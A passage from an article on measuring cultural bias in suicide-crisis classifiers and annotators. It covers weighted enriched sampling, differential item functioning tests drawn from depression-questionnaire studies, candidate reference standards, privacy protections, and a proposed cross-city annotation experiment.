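The calculation also assumes that the 118 crises come from 118 different people. Someone in crisis may send 20 messages in one evening using the same idiom, and a classifier that misses one will probably miss most of the others. A developer that counts messages instead of people will overestimate how much evidence it has.

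### Enriched samples

A developer can read fewer items by using an enriched sample, which contains more of the items that look risky. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a method for online platforms that is more likely to select items with higher risk scores from a model. It then weights each selected item by 1/p, where p is the item's chance of selection, so an item with a 1-in-200 chance counts as 200 items.

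An enriched sample overstates recall without such weights, because it contains mostly the kinds of message that the model already detects. Weighting makes the estimate accurate on average, but it can be very unstable. In the second community above, the classifier misses 150 crises among about 990,000 unflagged messages, and its true recall is 70%. If annotators read all the flagged messages and 5,000 of the others, they have a 47% chance of finding no missed crises, in which case they would estimate recall at 100%. If they find one, it counts as 198 and the estimate falls to 64%. If they find two, the estimate falls to 47%.

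Two published studies had this problem. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) evaluates a model that searches police crash reports for harm to pregnancies. It notes that sensitivity (recall) depends on the cases the model classifies as negative, but its sample includes only 25 reports with scores below 0.30. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) aimed for equal numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts. It still had difficulty reaching its target of 100 confirmed problems, so its estimates of sensitivity were imprecise.

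A developer can also search without the classifier it is testing, by collecting messages that contain expressions from a local glossary or messages that users sent in the days before they stated a suicidal intention outright. Both methods can find messages that the classifier scored as safe, though the second finds only people who eventually speak plainly. The developer should keep these messages separate from its random sample. *RealCompanion* (2026), a test of how well models understand people over long conversations, likewise uses its enriched sample for comparisons but calculates every rate that describes normal traffic from its proportional sample alone.

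### Equal severity, different labels

Even accurate recall figures can mislead if one community's crises are more severe than another's. Suppose annotators recognise 60% of passive ideation and 90% of active ideation, regardless of the writer's community. Recall would be 66% in a community where 80% of crises involve passive ideation, and 84% in one where only 20% do. That 18-point gap would come from the difference in severity, not from annotators misreading either culture.

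Psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, can separate these explanations by testing for differential item functioning (DIF). A question shows DIF if people with the same underlying severity have different chances of giving an answer depending on their group. *Measurement invariance testing of the PHQ-9 in a multi-ethnic population in Europe* (Galenkamp, Stronks and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a Turkish and a Dutch person who are equally depressed. If the question on fatigue is fair, both should be equally likely to say they have felt tired on more than half of the days. A crisis label would show DIF if two users were equally suicidal but annotators flagged only the one who wrote "I want to die", because they did not recognise the other's idiom.

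One common method is the Mantel–Haenszel test, which *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes for assessments of job skills. It sorts people into bands of equal severity and compares the communities within each band. The numbers below are invented, with 100 people from each community in each band.

| Severity | First community: crisis label (A) | No crisis label (B) | Second community: crisis label (C) | No crisis label (D) |
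|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive ideation | 60 | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Active ideation | 90 | 10 | 80 | 20 |

With N people in each band, the combined odds ratio is

Σ(A × D / N) / Σ(B × C / N) = 27 / 12 = 2.25

At equal severity, the odds of a crisis label are 2.25 times as high in the first community.

Reich, Rief and colleagues (2018), in *Cross-cultural validation of the German and Turkish versions of the PHQ-9*, tested a nine-question depression questionnaire for DIF. They compared 1,670 Germans without a migration background with 191 Turkish immigrants who answered in German. For each question, they estimated how depressed a person had to be to have an even chance of giving a particular answer or a more serious one. The immigrants reported appetite changes "nearly every day" at a lower level of depression than the Germans did (1.55 standard deviations on the depression scale, compared with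 2.07). The question on concentration also worked differently in the two groups, but the one on suicidal thoughts did not (2.29 for the Germans and 2.28 for the immigrants).

These differences did not visibly affect the comparison of total scores. The immigrants' average depression was one standard deviation higher whether or not the researchers included the two uneven questions.

To match people by severity, Reich and colleagues needed "anchor" questions that worked alike in both groups. They tested each question against the other eight, set aside any that differed, and repeated this until no more differed. The method works only if most questions are fair. If members of one group understated every symptom, all nine questions would shift together and the group would simply look less depressed. Similarly, a developer that matched users by the annotators' own severity scores would not notice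 if annotators underrated everything one community wrote.

Other studies differ on how common DIF is. Galenkamp and colleagues found none in the same questionnaire among 23,182 Amsterdam residents from six ethnic groups. Thoughts of death or self-harm were reported by 9.7% of the Turkish group and 5.3% of the Dutch group there, so a difference in raw rates doesn't prove that a question is biased. *Differential item functioning of the Geriatric Depression Scale‐short form* (Renn, Cross and colleagues, 2026) found DIF in 13 of 15 questions among 14,077 older people in the United States. Cognitive impairment had more influence than race, ethnicity or language.

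Wording can matter too. In *Psychometric Limitations of the Center for Epidemiologic Studies-Depression Scale*, a study of adults with HIV, White participants agreed more readily than Black participants that they felt "sad" or "depressed", while Black participants agreed more readily that they felt disliked. A rubric built around sadness could miss some distress that people describe as feeling disliked.

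In all these studies, people described themselves. A closer parallel to annotation is an autism assessment in which a trained observer scores a child's behaviour. *Analysis of Race and Sex Bias in the Autism Diagnostic Observation Schedule* reports that eight items worked differently for Black and White children, but this changed total scores by less than one point.

### What could serve as a reference?

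Matching users by severity requires a measure that doesn't depend on how annotators read the message. *Measurement Scales of Suicidal Ideation and Attitudes*, a systematic review, concluded that there is no gold standard.

The strongest candidate for a reference to check labels against is a structured clinical interview, because the clinician can ask the person about things the annotator has to guess. The interview has to happen soon after the message, before the person's state changes. The interviewer's wording also matters. Garg and colleagues cite research in which some health professionals asked about suicide in ways that invited patients to say no. Hospital records are a weaker reference. In the Boston data that Garg and colleagues examined, a physician independently reviewed only 2.6% of the notes.

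Many people also hide suicidal thoughts from an interviewer, which can make recall look too high. Suppose 100 users are suicidal and half admit it when asked. Those 50 may write more plainly, so the classifier catches 45 of them but only 20 of the other 50. Its true recall is 65%, but the developer would measure 90%. If concealment is more common in one community, the error will be larger there.

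A private questionnaire might reduce concealment. Harris, Wang and colleagues (2023) developed a free eight-question suicidality scale in *Measuring the suicidal mind*. In their tests, it worked similarly across ethnic groups and first languages, although everyone answered in English.

A clinician's opinion about what a patient will do next is much less useful. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* (Nock, Millner and colleagues, 2022) followed 1,818 psychiatric patients from a Boston emergency department. It measured how often a patient who later attempted suicide had a higher predicted risk than one who did not, where guessing would score 50%. Predictions based on clinicians' assessments scored 67% for the first month and 60% for six months. Predictions based on patients' own answers scored 76% and 77%, though they used at least 67 questions and two reaction-time tests. *Suicide risk assessment*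 (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which clinicians had judged 70% of the patients who later injured themselves not to be at risk.

Later events are a poor reference for the same reason. A crisis label describes the user's state at the time of writing, and most people who are suicidal do not die by suicide. Teismann and colleagues cite a study in which 0.3% of people with almost daily thoughts of death or self-harm died by suicide over four years. A developer that used deaths as its reference would count the other 99.7% as false alarms. A user might also survive because the chatbot recognised the danger.

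The developer could instead ask users a day or a week later what they had meant. But people may remember a bad night differently once it has passed or be too ashamed to admit how they felt, and those in the greatest danger may be the least likely to answer.

A developer could follow consenting volunteers and combine their messages, interviews and later accounts. Nock and colleagues enrolled 79% of the patients they approached, but only 60.6% of those who completed the first questionnaire answered the one-month survey. The study also excluded anyone who could not read English. Willingness to take part can vary by community. Among the people the Amsterdam researchers reached, 60% of the Dutch and 41% of the Turkish residents agreed to participate.

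### Recording culture without exposing people

A developer can't calculate recall by community without knowing which community each user belongs to. But a record that links a person's ethnic origin to a suspected suicidal crisis could do serious harm if it leaked, or if it reached the police in a country that punishes suicide attempts. Guessing a user's culture from their name or idioms would be less accurate than asking, and would take away their choice to keep it private.

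Country and language are less intrusive but less informative. They would distinguish most users in Dhaka from most users in Delhi, but they would not distinguish a Turkish immigrant in Berlin who writes in German from their neighbours. A panel of volunteers who state their own background, and can withdraw it later, would give better information about fewer people, and the developer would not need to record anyone else's background.

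Annotators' privacy needs protection too. If a project has only one Bambara speaker, colleagues can identify that person's labels without seeing a name. The project could store annotators' backgrounds separately from their labels and publish results only for groups above a minimum size. But this would hide results for the smallest groups, whose messages annotators may misread most. Giving approved researchers restricted access to the detailed data would be a reasonable compromise.

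### What should a data set say about its annotators?

Most published research gives too little information to judge whether annotators could understand the messages. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to examine 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The table shows how many tasks came with each kind of information.

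| Information | Share of tasks |
|---|---|
| How the project recruited annotators | 90.4% |
| Annotators' expertise | 86.5% |
| Annotation guidelines that others could use | 34.1% |
| Annotators' language proficiency | 24.0% |
| Annotators' training | 18.7% |

The figures may be too favourable because the researchers found the papers by searching for words related to annotation. They also counted annotators as native speakers if a paper reported an ethnicity that matched the language. Papers that used people to evaluate a model gave less detail than papers that created a data set, which is worrying for chatbot safety tests.

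For crisis labels, the documentation should state which languages annotators grew up with, where they have lived, and what clinical or practical training they had. It should also include the annotation guidelines and explain how the project handled disagreements. Garg and colleagues would also report how the project selected its cases, how many annotators contributed, and whether it merged uncertain labels with others. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn that requests for more detail should not lead projects to collect sensitive data they don't need. For example, a crisis project would rarely need to publish an annotator's political views or history of suicidal thoughts.

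### An experiment to separate culture from guidelines

One experiment could show whether a developer needs different annotators or better instructions. It would have annotators from different cultures label the same messages under each version of the guideline, then compare their labels with the results of clinical interviews.

Dhaka and Kolkata would make a good pair because people in both cities speak Bangla, so nobody would need a translation. Researchers would recruit people in each city who were suicidal and others who were grieving or under strain but not suicidal. Consenting participants would write to a chatbot in their own words. A local clinician would interview each of them within hours, without seeing the messages, and arrange help for anyone in danger. That help would not affect the reference standard, because the interview would already have recorded the person's state.

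Annotators from both cities would then label all the messages, just as a fair test of the in-group advantage needs each group to judge faces from both groups. The researchers would randomly give half the annotators in each city an ordinary guideline, and the other half one that lists possible local meanings and asks for separate ratings of severity and confidence. The table shows one possible result, with invented figures for recall on the Dhaka messages.

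| Annotators | Ordinary guideline | Guideline with local meanings |
|---|---|---|
| From Dhaka | 85% | 88% |
| From Kolkata | 70% | 84% |

Here the new guideline shrinks the gap from 15 points to four, so the developer could keep most of its annotators and train them better. If the Kolkata annotators had reached only 72% with the new guideline, the developer would need to recruit annotators in Dhaka.

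Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, used a statistical model that would suit this experiment. It allows for some annotators being stricter than others and some texts being harder. In their study, 43 American clinicians and trainees rated 829 chatbot replies, but only one person rated each reply, so the results can't show how several people would read the same text. With several annotators per message, the researchers could estimate

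log-odds of a crisis label = b₀ + b₁ × same city + b₂ × new guideline + b₃ × (same city × new guideline) + annotator effect + message effect

where "same city" is 1 if the annotator and the writer come from the same city and 0 otherwise, and "new guideline" works the same way. A negative b₃ would mean that the guideline helps outsiders more than insiders. The researchers should plan for more than 118 suicidal participants per city, because b₃ measures a difference between two differences and is harder to estimate than a single gap.

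The developer would fit the model once to messages from suicidal participants, to compare recall, and again to messages from the other participants, to compare false alarms. If the new guideline raised recall and false alarms by a similar amount, it would mostly have made annotators quicker to flag everything. If annotators from both cities missed the same 30% of crises under either guideline, those messages probably don't contain enough information for anyone to judge, and it would be better to have the chatbot ask the user.
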